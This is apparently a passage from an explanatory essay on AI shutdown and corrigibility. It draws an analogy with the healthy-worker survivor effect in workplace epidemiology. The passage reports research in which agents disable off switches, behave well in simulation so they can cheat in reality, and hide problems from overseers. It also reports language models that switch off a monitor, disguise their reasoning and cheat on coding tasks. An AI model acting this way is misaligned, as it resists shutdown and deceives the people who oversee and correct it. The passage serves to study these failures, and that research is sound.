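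In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber and colleagues, neither the human nor the assistant necessarily knows the true state of the world. Each receives a private observation, and both get the same payoff and know the structure of the game. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a paper for a January 2026 workshop, describes the surprising consequence that the assistant may become less willing to wait if the human has more information or if the assistant itself has less. When the assistant decides to wait, the human also learns something about what it has seen.

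*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies this signal. A request for oversight reveals the agent's situation if the agent asks only in that situation, but not if it asks in every situation. In the earlier example of jobs with errors, suppose that only the agent can see an error and that it shares the overseer's goal. If it asks for approval before every job, she knows only that one job in five is faulty. Approving is worth 2 to her on average, so she always approves. If it asks only when it has found an error, she knows the job is faulty and stops it, which raises the average value to 8.

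In both cases, the record shows only that the agent asked. The probability of a press after that record is 0 under the first plan and 1 under the second. The natural course therefore has the same problem as a dynamic regime. Logs from the first plan don't show how the overseer would respond to the second, because her rule depends on the agent's plan as well as the record.

### Asking before every action

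In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent makes a series of decisions, choosing in each state whether to act on its own or ask for oversight. If there is only one decision and oversight can only permit the action or shut the agent down, this becomes the off-switch game. However, the agent asks for oversight because of the rewards it has learned to expect, rather than because it is uncertain about what the human wants, as in the off-switch game.

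Nayebi makes deference a goal in itself. The agent has five utility functions, which reward it, in order of priority, for waiting for approval, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Nayebi proves that, in a single-step setting with suitable weights, every optimal plan waits for approval whenever it can. The rewards for telling the truth and keeping the switch usable directly address the risk that the agent shapes the record or the button. However, the agent has to ask about every action, so a task with 10,000 actions needs 10,000 approvals. Nayebi also has to assume vigilance and caution, as Carey and Everitt define them, to show that the human benefits.

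Nayebi argues that corrigibility at each step isn't enough over longer runs, because oversight can erode gradually. An agent might take over one more of its overseer's routine jobs each day. It could obey every request, and after fifty days nobody else would know how to run the site. Solving the one-step problem for day 50 would show that stopping the agent had become harmful, but by then people would already depend on it. Nayebi adds a measure of lost human control to the model, from 0 for full control to 1 for none. The agent may not take any action that raises the expected value of this measure by more than doing nothing would. This rule would apply from the first day, provided that designers could measure how much control people lose with each job.

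Nayebi's multi-step theorem is meant to show that small errors in learning or planning lead to only a small chance of failure, but its conditions leave very little room. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to exceed

2 × B_max × γ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the weight that the agent gives to the next step relative to the current one, and B_max is the largest total the five utilities can contribute in one step. The smallest margin is less than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, while B_max is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which describes an extremely short-sighted agent.

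The bound on failure also multiplies the errors by the sum of γ^(−t) over all steps, counting from t = 0. With γ below 1/9, this sum is more than 400 million for a ten-step run. The bound on the meter is also loose. If no failure occurs, the theorem shows that the probability of the meter rising above a level λ is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)). Even for λ close to 1, this upper bound is about 0.95 after ten steps and 0.99 after fifty.

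## Static and dynamic exposure in workplace studies

Officials who set workplace limits for dust and chemicals also have to choose between a static and a dynamic framing. They can estimate the harm a substance would do to people who breathed it for a whole career, or the harm it does to people who can leave the job when it makes them ill, and the two estimates can differ severalfold.

### Why the longest-serving workers look healthiest

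People who stay in a job tend to be healthier than people who leave it. Epidemiologists call this the healthy-worker survivor effect. *The Evolving Concept of the Healthy Worker Survivor Effect* (Arrighi and Hertz-Picciotto, 1994) traces its documentation back more than 100 years. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, Ethel Gilbert's 1982 paper on the effect raised questions that Robins set out to answer in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*.

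Suppose 1,000 people start work at a dusty factory. The dust gives 200 of them asthma in the first year, and those 200 leave. Later, 20 of them develop a serious lung disease, while none of the 800 who stay for 20 years do. In the factory's records, the risk of disease is 10% after one year of dust and zero after 20 years, so longer exposure seems to protect people. But suppose 120 of the 200 would have developed the disease if they had stayed. Keeping everyone at work for 20 years would then have caused 120 cases, compared with the 20 that occurred when people left after developing asthma.

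Robins tried his method on the records of copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic. He found that arsenic raised deaths from lung cancer and deaths overall, which the standard methods had failed to detect.

Picciotto, Kelly-Reif and colleagues (2026), in *How to identify the healthy worker survivor effect empirically*, looked for the effect among 13,215 people who had worked at US plants that sterilise products with ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic and irritant gas. Those who stayed longer were less likely to die of breast cancer or of cancers of the blood and lymph system, although the second result was not statistically significant. Those with higher exposure in one year were more likely to leave the next. Picciotto and colleagues conclude that earlier studies of these workers underestimated the danger, but their test can't measure by how much. A Texas state agency had judged the effect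 irrelevant to breast cancer from this gas, and used that judgement to disregard the evidence linking higher exposure to higher risk.

Most published studies of this kind still don't properly correct for the healthy worker survivor effect. *Confounding and the healthy worker survivor effect*, a 2026 review of research on medical radiation workers, found that only 3 of 16 studies tried to. All three adjusted for length of employment, which doesn't remove the effect when exposure itself causes people to leave their jobs.

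### Four simulated workforces

Izano, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Contrasting causal effects of workplace interventions*, simulated 500 cohorts of 50,000 workers and followed them for up to 20 years. In the simulation, only susceptible workers can have a health event, such as asthma, or develop the disease under study. Exposure raises the risk of disease directly and by causing the health event. Workers leave only if they are in poor health.

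The static intervention keeps everyone at work and exposed for all 20 years. The dynamic intervention exposes people only while they remain employed. Izano and colleagues compared each with no exposure. The risk difference is the share of workers who develop the disease with exposure minus the share who develop it without.

| Scenario | Static risk difference | Dynamic risk difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
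| 1. Workers leave the year after a health event, which moderately raises the risk of disease | 0.42 | 0.07 | 6.0 |
| 2. The health event raises the risk of disease more strongly | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 3. Workers leave ten years after the health event | 0.42 | 0.32 | 1.3 |
| 4. The health event can happen only in the first year | 0.43 | 0.05 | 8.6 |

In the first scenario, exposure raises the risk of disease by 42 percentage points if everyone has to stay (the static intervention), but by only 7 if people can leave (the dynamic regime). The gap takes time to develop, and after ten years the increases are only 7 and 3 points. The static one then rises steeply, while the dynamic one levels off because many of the workers most at risk have left.

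In the second scenario, the health event accounts for more of the damage. It has already happened by the time a worker leaves, and leaving can't undo it, so the dynamic effect is closer to the static one.

The third scenario changes only the delay. Nobody leaves during the first ten years, so the two interventions are the same until then. By year 20, the workers who eventually left have accumulated so much exposure that the dynamic effect is about three quarters of the static one.

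The fourth scenario has the widest gap because the health event screens out susceptible workers early. Those who react to the exposure do so in their first year, then leave before they have accumulated much of it. The ratio of 8.6 is approximate because a dynamic effect reported as 0.05 could be anywhere from 0.045 to 0.055, but rounding can't explain the whole difference from the first scenario.

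### Why the static effect is harder to estimate

Izano and colleagues could calculate both effects because they had written the equations that generated the workers' histories. An epidemiologist usually has only company records. In the first scenario, everyone who has a health event leaves the following year, so the records would contain nobody who fell ill and then stayed for the rest of the 20 years. The static effect depends on what would happen to such people. Positivity therefore fails, as it did when there were no cases of an alarm without a press.

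In the third scenario, by contrast, the records could show up to ten years of work after a health event. Records are therefore least informative about the static effect when people leave work quickly, which is when the static and dynamic effects are far apart.

Estimating the static effect also requires ignorability for the decision to leave, which fails if people quit because of early symptoms they never reported. Estimating the dynamic effect doesn't require this assumption, because people leave as they normally would. Both still require an adequate account of who receives how much exposure while at work.

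A statistical method can't make up for missing cases. One common method gives each worker a weight inversely proportional to the probability of their exposure history, so that people with rare histories stand in for others like them. If no ill worker stays in the job, there is nobody to give the extra weight to. *Re: Adjustment for Duration of Employment in Occupational Epidemiology* (2024), a letter in a scientific journal, warns against using this method for the healthy-worker survivor effect when positivity fails, as it does here.

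Another method, g-estimation, estimates the effect of exposure separately at each time and then combines the results. Brown, Picciotto and colleagues (2017), in *The Healthy Worker Survivor Effect*, explain that g-estimation avoids intervening on employment by assuming that exposure would affect people who have left in the same way as people still at work. This assumption may be reasonable for some substances, but the records can't confirm it because nobody has workplace exposure after leaving.

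### A working life of 45 years

Despite these difficulties, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) usually tries to answer the static question. By law, it must set limits under which, as far as feasible, no employee will suffer serious harm "even if such employee has regular exposure" throughout a working life. Izano and colleagues report that people typically read this as calling for the static effect of 45 years of exposure.

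OSHA (2006) counted those 45 years from age 20 to 65 in its chromium rule. According to an interpretation letter (OSHA, 2011), the agency usually assumes 8 hours a day, 5 days a week and 48 weeks a year, which comes to 86,400 hours over a career. It also used 45 years for silica, a mineral dust that scars the lungs. OSHA estimated that halving the general industry limit for silica would reduce deaths from silicosis from 11 to 7 per 1,000 workers (*North America's Building Trades Unions v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration*, D.C. Circuit, 2017).

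The Department of Labor's draft rule *Requirements for DOL Agencies' Assessment of Occupational Health Risks* (2008) proposed replacing the standard figure of 45 years with the average career length in each industry where good data existed. It reported that only about 0.1% of workers had been with their current employer for 45 years or more.

The advocacy group Public Citizen objected in *Comments Opposing Addition of Steps in Proceedings to Regulate Occupational Hazards* that a welder who moves between building sites has new employers but the same hazards. It also warned that halving the assumed career would double the permitted exposure under the linear risk models that OSHA typically uses. The Department of Labor withdrew the proposal a year later. Its withdrawal notice, *Requirements for DOL Agencies' Assessment of Occupational Health Risks* (2009), explained that the assumed 45-year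 career was based on the words "no employee" and "even if" in the law and had never been based on evidence about typical careers.

The static question also has a practical advantage. Brown and colleagues point out that if people can leave, a higher exposure may produce less disease than a lower one even though the substance is harmful. Suppose workers can tolerate 2 units of an irritant a year for 20 years, but 10 units a year makes them ill enough to quit after the first year. They accumulate 40 units under the strict limit and 10 under the lax one. A regulator who looked only at the dynamic effect could wrongly conclude that the lax limit was safer.

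However, researchers who ask about a static intervention may not estimate its effect correctly. According to the D.C. Circuit, each of the key studies behind the silica rule measured exposure as a cumulative total. If silica exposure caused workers to leave their jobs, traditional regressions using these totals would have the bias that Robins identified, and the estimates for a full career would be too low.

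A regulator can ask the static question, setting the limit as though everyone will stay for 45 years, and still add a dynamic safeguard that helps people leave when they fall ill. Unions challenged the silica rule partly because it had no protections for workers whose doctors recommended moving them away from the dust, and the court told OSHA to reconsider the omission.

### Leaving work and being shut down

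The comparison with AI oversight is only an analogy. Leaving work corresponds to being shut down, the health event to an alarm, and the disease to serious damage by the agent. The static intervention corresponds to never pressing the shutdown button, and the dynamic one to letting an overseer stop the agent when she sees trouble.

On this analogy, the two framings should differ most when oversight is early and sensitive, as in the fourth scenario. An overseer who stops an agent at the first sign of danger prevents most of the damage the same plan would do if uninterrupted. If she reacts only after ten more steps, or if the alarm sounds when most of the damage has already happened, she prevents less of it. The simulated ratios don't apply to oversight, since they depend on the disease model.

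Logs of overseen agents could also show a survivor effect. If an overseer stops dangerous runs early, the longest runs will tend to be the safest, as the workers with 20 years of dust exposure were the healthiest. The low rate of damage partly depends on her interventions. If a developer inferred that longer runs are safe in general and told her to intervene less, the result would move from the dynamic effect towards the static one.

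The static framing is cautious for a regulator because it counts the harm people would suffer if they couldn't leave. It can have the opposite effect for an agent choosing its own plans, as when it made the warehouse agent's reckless plan score higher than the careful one. A developer could use a static intervention to measure how dangerous a plan would be without oversight, but that doesn't make it safe for the agent to score the plan that way.

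The analogy has a more basic limit, which is that the simulated workers don't plan around the rule that removes them. Fixed equations determine who falls ill and who leaves, so no simulated worker hides a symptom to keep a job. Real workers might, and the silica rule lets them keep most of their medical results from their employer. An agent that re-plans when its overseer's rule changes could hide problems much more systematically.

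The first and third scenarios give a rough idea of how concealment could change the two effects. Suppose the workers in the first scenario hid their health events for ten years and so kept their jobs for as long as those in the third. The static effect would still be 0.42, because it is already calculated as if everyone stayed, but the dynamic effect would rise from 0.07 to 0.32.

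## Agents that learn while being interrupted

An agent that learns while it works has a similar problem to an epidemiologist with a company's records. It may need to know the value a plan would have if nobody ever interrupted it, but its experience comes from runs in which people did interrupt, often because of what the agent was doing. Some learning algorithms can recover this static value from such experience, while others learn the value of the natural course.

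In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Orseau and Armstrong asked in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) how to stop human interruptions from distorting what such an agent learns. MIRI, Soares's institute, announced the paper in *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) and presented it as a new angle on corrigibility.

Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry in a box from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a human shuts it down and takes it inside, so it earns nothing. The robot therefore earns an average of 0.5 per trip outside and learns to stay in and sort, although its designers care more about the boxes outside. Orseau and Armstrong expect that deleting the interrupted trips from the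 robot's experience would also introduce a bias.

### Interruptions as part of the agent

Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. I(h) is 1 if the human calls for an interruption after the history h and 0 if not, though it can also take values in between. π_INT is the policy the robot follows while interrupted, such as standing still. θ_t is the probability that the robot obeys the call at time t. If its own policy is π, it takes action a with probability

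θ_t I(h) × π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t I(h)) × π(a | h)

With θ_t = 0.9, the robot obeys nine presses in ten and carries on through the tenth.

Orseau and Armstrong call a policy π safely interruptible if, for every I and every π_INT, some sequence of θ_t rising to 1 makes the following difference shrink to zero:

V(best policy, no more interruptions) − V(π, no more interruptions)

Both values start from the robot's actual history, including interruptions. The definition therefore combines a past from the natural course with a static intervention on the future. A weaker version requires only that the difference between the two values shrink on average over time.

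The intervention acts on the robot's response to a button press, so in the imagined future people may keep pressing the button without effect, like the guard with the detonator. The guarantee covers only the channels the designers specify, so the robot could still learn to avoid a colleague who pulls out its plug.

### Why Q-learning works and Sarsa doesn't

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms. Each keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After every step, it moves one entry a little towards a target:

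Q-learning: r + γ × max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a_next)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state and γ is the weight on future reward. Sarsa uses a_next, the action the robot takes next, while Q-learning uses the action with the highest value in its table, even if the robot takes a different one.

Suppose that a robot can stay inside and sort for a reward of 0.6, or go outside, where it can carry a box for 1 or return empty-handed for 0. It rains half the time, and the human makes the robot return whenever it does. Q-learning and Sarsa both learn the values of carrying and returning correctly. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning values going outside at 1, the better of the two, so a robot using it goes out. Sarsa averages over the actions the robot actually took, including the forced returns, and gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so a robot using Sarsa stays in.

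Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by drawing the action in the target from the robot's own policy, even when the human has just imposed a different one. Their version, Safe-Sarsa, also ends up valuing the trip at 1. In terms of the g-formula, Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa learn how the world responds to each action and leave out the interrupter's factor, which Sarsa includes.

This works only if each update goes to the table entry for the action that took place. If the log records "carry" on the days when the human took the robot inside, consistency fails, because the label covers both carrying and being taken inside. The entry for carrying then falls to 0.5, and the Q-learning robot stays inside too.

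### How often the robot must ignore the button

Suppose a human always stops the robot just before it drives off a loading dock. The robot never observes the reward for driving off, so its estimate of that action's value stays at whatever number the programmer started with. If that number was 5, the robot will keep heading for the dock, even though driving off earns no reward.

The convergence proofs therefore require the robot to try every action in every state infinitely often. This is positivity for a learner, and it is why θ_t has to approach 1 slowly. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, with its constants set to 1, the robot explores with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state and ignores a press with probability 1/√n. With two actions, the chance that it tries the one it currently likes less, despite a press, is at least

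½ × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/(2n).

The sum of these chances grows without limit, so the robot tries the action infinitely often, but at this minimum rate it does so only about seven times in a million visits. If the chance of ignoring a press fell as 1/n instead, the sum would never exceed about 1.3, and the robot might never learn what it needed to.

Under the slower schedule, a robot that meets a press on each of its first 10,000 visits ignores about 199 of them. This carries the same danger as an overseer leaving alarms unanswered at random. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for people to be able to stop an agent at any point, which rules out this kind of learning in deployment, so a simulator would be a better place for it.

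Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weaker guarantee for an idealised, uncomputable agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. It ignores a press at step t with probability 1/log(t + 1), which is still 7% after a million steps. But it may need several uninterrupted steps in a row to rule out a wrong theory of its environment. If it needs five and faces a press at each, its chance of getting them after a million steps is about two in a million.

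Modern agents use neural networks instead of tables, and a network can infer missing cases from similar ones. Thorstad uses this point against a model in which training does not constrain behaviour in new situations, since trained systems reliably refuse kinds of theft they have never encountered. But the value of an unanswered press then depends on the assumption that it resembles other cases. Thorstad also raises the worry that current training includes little experience of shutdown requests.

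### When the human can see the rain

So far, rain has only been the human's reason to interrupt. Suppose it also damages the robot, so that carrying a box in the rain is worth −2. The robot has no rain sensor, and the human always stops it in time. So it only carries boxes on dry days, and Q-learning values carrying at 1. If nobody ever interrupted, the average value of carrying a box would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5.

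Ignorability fails here, as it did with the hidden flaw, but the scheme can repair this if the state the robot sees includes the press. The robot ignores presses at random, so the ignored presses are a representative sample of all presses. It learns that carrying on is worth −2 after a press and 1 otherwise. Each case occurs half the time, so it gets the correct average of −0.5.

This is a small case of off-policy evaluation, which means judging one plan from data gathered under another. Andersen and Zhao (2025), in *A Graphical Approach to State Variable Selection in Off-policy Learning*, point out that much of reinforcement learning implicitly assumes ignorability. The assumption is harmless in chess, where the board contains everything a move needs to depend on, but much less safe for records of human decisions.

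Andersen and Zhao simulated a shipping company whose staff set container prices partly on rumours about competitors. An algorithm learned a pricing policy from 100,000 simulated runs that didn't record the rumours. Its policy earned 9.7% more than the staff when the rumours mattered least, and 3.4% less when they mattered most. In another version, customers compared each price with the previous one. The learned policy earned 15% less than the staff when the algorithm's state left out the previous price, and 62% more when the state included it.

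An agent that learns from its overseer's button presses likewise needs a state that includes whatever led her to press the button. When the agent can't observe part of the situation, the latest observation is generally not enough. The agent may then have to include the whole history in its state, which makes positivity harder to satisfy.

### Overrides that depend on the whole policy

A human supervisor might also test an agent in simulation first, and step in because of what it did there. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalised the 2016 framework to cover this. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one function to the usual model of states, actions and rewards:

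P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a takes place in state s if the agent's policy is π

The function takes the whole policy as an input, so the supervisor can respond to what the agent would do in other situations, or even to the inner workings of its network.

The experiments compared Q-learning with two forms of Sarsa and an evolution strategy. Like Safe-Sarsa, Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, while Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually taken. The evolution strategy tries out whole policies and keeps those that get more reward.

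In the paper's main experiment, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation and forces it to abort, with a penalty of 3, if the policy exploits the flaw. All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended in the same policy. The averages below follow from the rules of the task.

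| Algorithm | Prefers | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task would earn a reward of 1.8. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa act as though there were no supervisor, so the supervisor catches them every time they enter reality. The evolution strategy behaves well in the simulation so that it can cheat in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be the best, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

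Two grid worlds show the drawback of ignoring overrides. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which 90% of its moves are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch but avoided the whisky. An agent that ignores every change to its actions also ignores damage to itself. Designers can get the right behaviour in both worlds by recording the whisky's effect as part of the environment and the supervisor's intervention as an override.

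Empirical Sarsa sometimes has no stable policy to converge to. Suppose an agent can stop with a reward of 2, stop with −2, or collect 1 and choose again, with γ = 0.9. A supervisor replaces "continue" with the −2 exit only if the policy continues with probability 1. If that probability is below 1, continuing is worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and looks best. If it is 1, continuing is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so stopping with 2 looks better. Randomising resolved a similar loop for Taylor's agent, but it doesn't help here because the supervisor's rule changes abruptly at probability 1.

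Neither paper establishes how interruption affects policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a policy towards actions that brought more reward. Langlois and Everitt tested one, REINFORCE, on a choice between options worth 1, 0 and −1, with an override that favoured whatever the policy tended to avoid. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the best option and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy learned to choose mostly the worst option and earned 0.55. REINFORCE divided its choices between the top two and earned −0.54, so it neither ignored the override nor exploited it. PPO and A2C, which Cullen and colleagues used in their grid worlds, are also policy-gradient methods, so the guarantees for Q-learning don't apply to them.

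### Handing back control

*Discovering Agents* later redrew the model's causal diagram to make clear that the agent sees the current state when it decides, but not whether an override will follow. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to drones with incomplete information. An onboard collision-avoidance system may take over from the navigation policy because it has detected a hazard missing from the policy's data, so the rain problem arises here too.

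Conrad and colleagues study what happens when the policy regains control after an override. The policy relies on a memory of what it has seen, and during the override that memory keeps updating on manoeuvres the policy didn't choose. In simulations, this made collisions more likely after the policy regained control. Of three redesigned memories that take the interruption into account, the best cut these collisions by 74%. The 2016 definition requires good decisions after an interrupted history, but only in the limit of endless learning, so it doesn't cover a drone's first emergency.

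### Rewards as if no correction had come

*Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson, builds the static value into the reward. The agent first gains the ability to refuse any correction at no cost, so each action now includes a choice to accept or refuse. The new reward for an action is the value it would have under the original goal if the agent refused, plus a bonus δ for accepting:

R(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ

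R(s, a, refuse) = Q(s, a, refuse)

Suppose an agent must cross a tile that sends a shutdown signal with probability 0.9. Going straight to its target is worth 24 if the agent arrives. Pressing a button that disables the signal takes longer and makes the trip worth 20. With δ = 8, the values are as follows.

| Route | Original goal, refuse | Original goal, accept | New reward, refuse | New reward, accept |
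|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 24 | 2.4 | 24 | 32 |
| Button first | 20 | 20 | 20 | 28 |

An agent that had to accept shutdown under the original goal would press the button, since doing so is worth 20 rather than 2.4. Under the new reward, it goes straight and accepts shutdown. It receives the reward when it selects an action, before anything happens, and gives no weight to later rewards, so it gains nothing by tampering with its goal afterwards.

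The "refuse" value is a static intervention that the agent can carry out, so designers can gather data on it. In Hudson's approach, the agent can refuse corrections during an initial training phase. Later, it can refuse at random in some of its actions, so that examples of refusal don't run out. When no correction arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same results, so one run can update the estimates for both.

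That last shortcut needs care if corrections carry information. In the hidden-flaw example, the 500 unpressed runs were worth 9 on average, and the 500 pressed runs would have been worth 1 if they had continued. If the agent refuses one press in twenty, it gets 25 of those runs, and simply pooling them with the others gives

(500 × 9 + 25 × 1) / 525 ≈ 8.6.

Counting each refused press twenty times gives the correct value, 5. The random refusals provide the missing cases, but only if training weights them correctly.

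Hudson tested the method in a grid world like the one above, training 64 agents of each type. With the signal active, the transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs in two versions of the world, about as often as the tile triggered a shutdown request. No other type exceeded 10%. Agents that couldn't refuse pressed the button in 62.5% and 79.7% of runs. In a second world, agents collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision could trigger a correction. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervision. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked about 5 unripe fruits per run unsupervised and 0.3 supervised. The transformed agents accepted about 98% of corrections there.

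The argument depends on refusal having no downside for the agent. If an overseer whose button fails goes to the circuit breaker, as in the earlier example, the agent does best under the new reward by locking the breaker and then obeying the button. This is partly intended, since the desired behaviour in the first grid world includes disabling a second shutdown tile that isn't an approved channel. But people then depend on the approved channel working.

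Experiments by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), cited in *ShutdownMod*, show that some current language models tamper with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Hudson tested the transformation on three language models by changing only their instructions. The models could pass their coding tasks only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed the plan. They could switch the monitor off, and did so 73% of the time when told to pass without getting caught. With the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

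However, the transformed instructions told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to disable it. The result may mostly show that the models follow instructions. Hudson leaves training a language model on the new reward to future work. The models still cheated on 92% of the tasks, because the transformation changes how an agent responds to correction but not the rest of its goal.

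## Press histories drawn at random or from a baseline plan

Hudson's transformed reward scores each action as though the agent had refused every correction, so a sign that a correction is coming doesn't affect the score. Designs that fix the presses in advance share this drawback. In Taylor's setting, an agent that could tell from a coin toss whether a press was coming still ignored the toss.

A less drastic approach also keeps the agent from gaining by influencing the button. Designers can choose a reference plan, called the baseline, and have the agent imagine the presses that the overseer would have made if the agent had followed that plan. If lightning strikes the building, she presses the button in the imagined world too. But the imagined presses don't respond to anything the agent does differently from the baseline.

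### Presses under a baseline plan

Write π0 for the baseline plan and B(π0) for the oversight history that this particular run would have had under it. U(π, b) is the utility of the run if the agent follows π and something forces the presses to equal b. The agent picks the plan with the highest

score(π) = E[U(π, B(π0))]

In the coin game, the button is pressed exactly when the coin lands heads, whatever the agent makes. So every baseline plan gives the same presses as the real run. The plan of making a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails now scores its real value of 5, instead of the 2.5 it scored under Taylor's objective, so the agent chooses it.

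Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed this idea for any "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a user's political beliefs. Their agent maximises the effect of its action along every causal path except those through the delicate part. They prove that this amounts to holding the delicate part at the values it would have had under a default action, and that the agent then has no instrumental control incentive over it. If the button is the delicate part, the result is the score above.

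In one test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in, while an agent that scores its actions with the person's position held fixed takes the long path. The researchers then made a tenth of the second agent's actions random, so that it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. When that happened, it took the short path, because it responds to the person's position without trying to change it.

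The agent in this test holds the position at its current value, so its baseline restarts at every step. The baseline's starting point also matters for a shutdown button. Suppose the agent does something alarming at step 1, and by step 2 the overseer is reaching for the button. If the baseline starts at the beginning of the run, the overseer in it never became alarmed, so the agent ignores that she is about to press. If it restarts at step 2, the agent considers what she would do if it behaved well from now on. She would probably still press, so the agent prepares to stop. But at step 1 the agent doesn't count this later press as a consequence of its action, so it may want to stop its later self from taking the press into account. The proposal to recalculate the odds of a press at each step had the same problem.

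Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the baseline. The most principled is to simulate the world under a plan that the designers trust. A cruder way is to predict how the delicate part usually changes, and the crudest is to freeze it at its present value. If the delicate part is a button that is currently unpressed, freezing it gives the static intervention "never pressed".

The baseline doesn't have to be a good plan, since the agent never follows it. Armstrong and O'Rourke asked whether a concert customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. That plan had an expected reward of −1, but it worked as a baseline because checking every ID revealed which customers were adults.

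For the warehouse agent, the careful plan is an obvious baseline. It sets off the alarm in a tenth of runs, and the overseer then presses the button. Suppose those runs are no more likely than others to contain a short cut. If the presses are taken from this baseline, the careful plan is worth 7.2, the reckless plan 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, and the plan that silences the alarm 0.9 × 14 = 12.6. As when the button is fixed as unpressed, the agent has no reason to hide or to be careful, and it still needs a separate mechanism to make it obey a real press.

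### The recanting witness

The figure of 13.5 assumes that the careful plan's alarms are independent of the reckless plan's short cuts, but both might depend on how crowded the warehouse is. If every run in which the careful plan would set off the alarm also contains a short cut, the imagined presses remove runs worth 20, and the reckless plan is worth 15 − 0.1 × 20 = 13. If none of those runs contains a short cut, the presses remove runs worth 10, and the reckless plan is worth 15 − 0.1 × 10 = 14.

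Experiments can't narrow this range. Designers can run each plan as often as they like and learn exactly how often it sets off the alarm. But to narrow the range, they would need to know how often both plans would have set off the alarm in the same run, which they can't observe because each run can follow only one plan.

A diagram with four variables shows where the difficulty comes from:

- A, the agent's plan, affects L, the record.
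- L affects B, the press.
- L also affects U, the utility, because an alarm comes with a lucrative short cut.
- B affects U.

The baseline score excludes the path A → L → B → U and includes the path A → L → U. Both paths start with the arrow from A to L, so to calculate the score, we have to give the record L its baseline value when the overseer looks at it and its real value when it affects the utility.

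Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable in L's position a recanting witness, because it takes the value it would have under one treatment on one path and under a different treatment on the other. They proved that when such a variable exists, no set of experiments can determine the effect along the chosen paths. When there is none, and no hidden variable influences two of the others, experiments are enough. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) restates the condition as a requirement that each arrow leaving the treatment carry only one treatment value.

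The proof uses two models that give the same results in every possible experiment. A shutdown version has three equally likely kinds of run, and the table shows whether the alarm sounds.

| Kind of run | Model 1, baseline plan | Model 1, new plan | Model 2, baseline plan | Model 2, new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes | No | No | No |

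In both models, the baseline plan sets off the alarm in two thirds of runs and the new plan in one third. The overseer presses if and only if she hears the alarm. A job succeeds if there is no alarm, no press and a fair coin lands the right way. Forcing any combination of the plan, the alarm and the press has the same results in both models.

If we combine the new plan with the baseline's presses, the job can succeed only in a run where neither plan would set off the alarm. Model 1 has no such run, so the probability of success is 0. In Model 2, the third kind of run qualifies, so the probability is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

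Avin and colleagues also give a medical example that suggests when a designer can avoid the problem. The HIV drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Pneumonia affects survival directly as well as through the antibiotics, so experiments can't determine the effect of AZT with the antibiotics held as they would have been without the drug. Experiments can determine the corresponding effect for painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

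An alarm that affected the agent's utility only by prompting a press would be like the headaches. The warehouse alarm is more like the pneumonia, because it sounds when the agent finds a valuable shortcut. Most useful alarms are probably like this, since they are meant to detect behaviour that changes the outcome.

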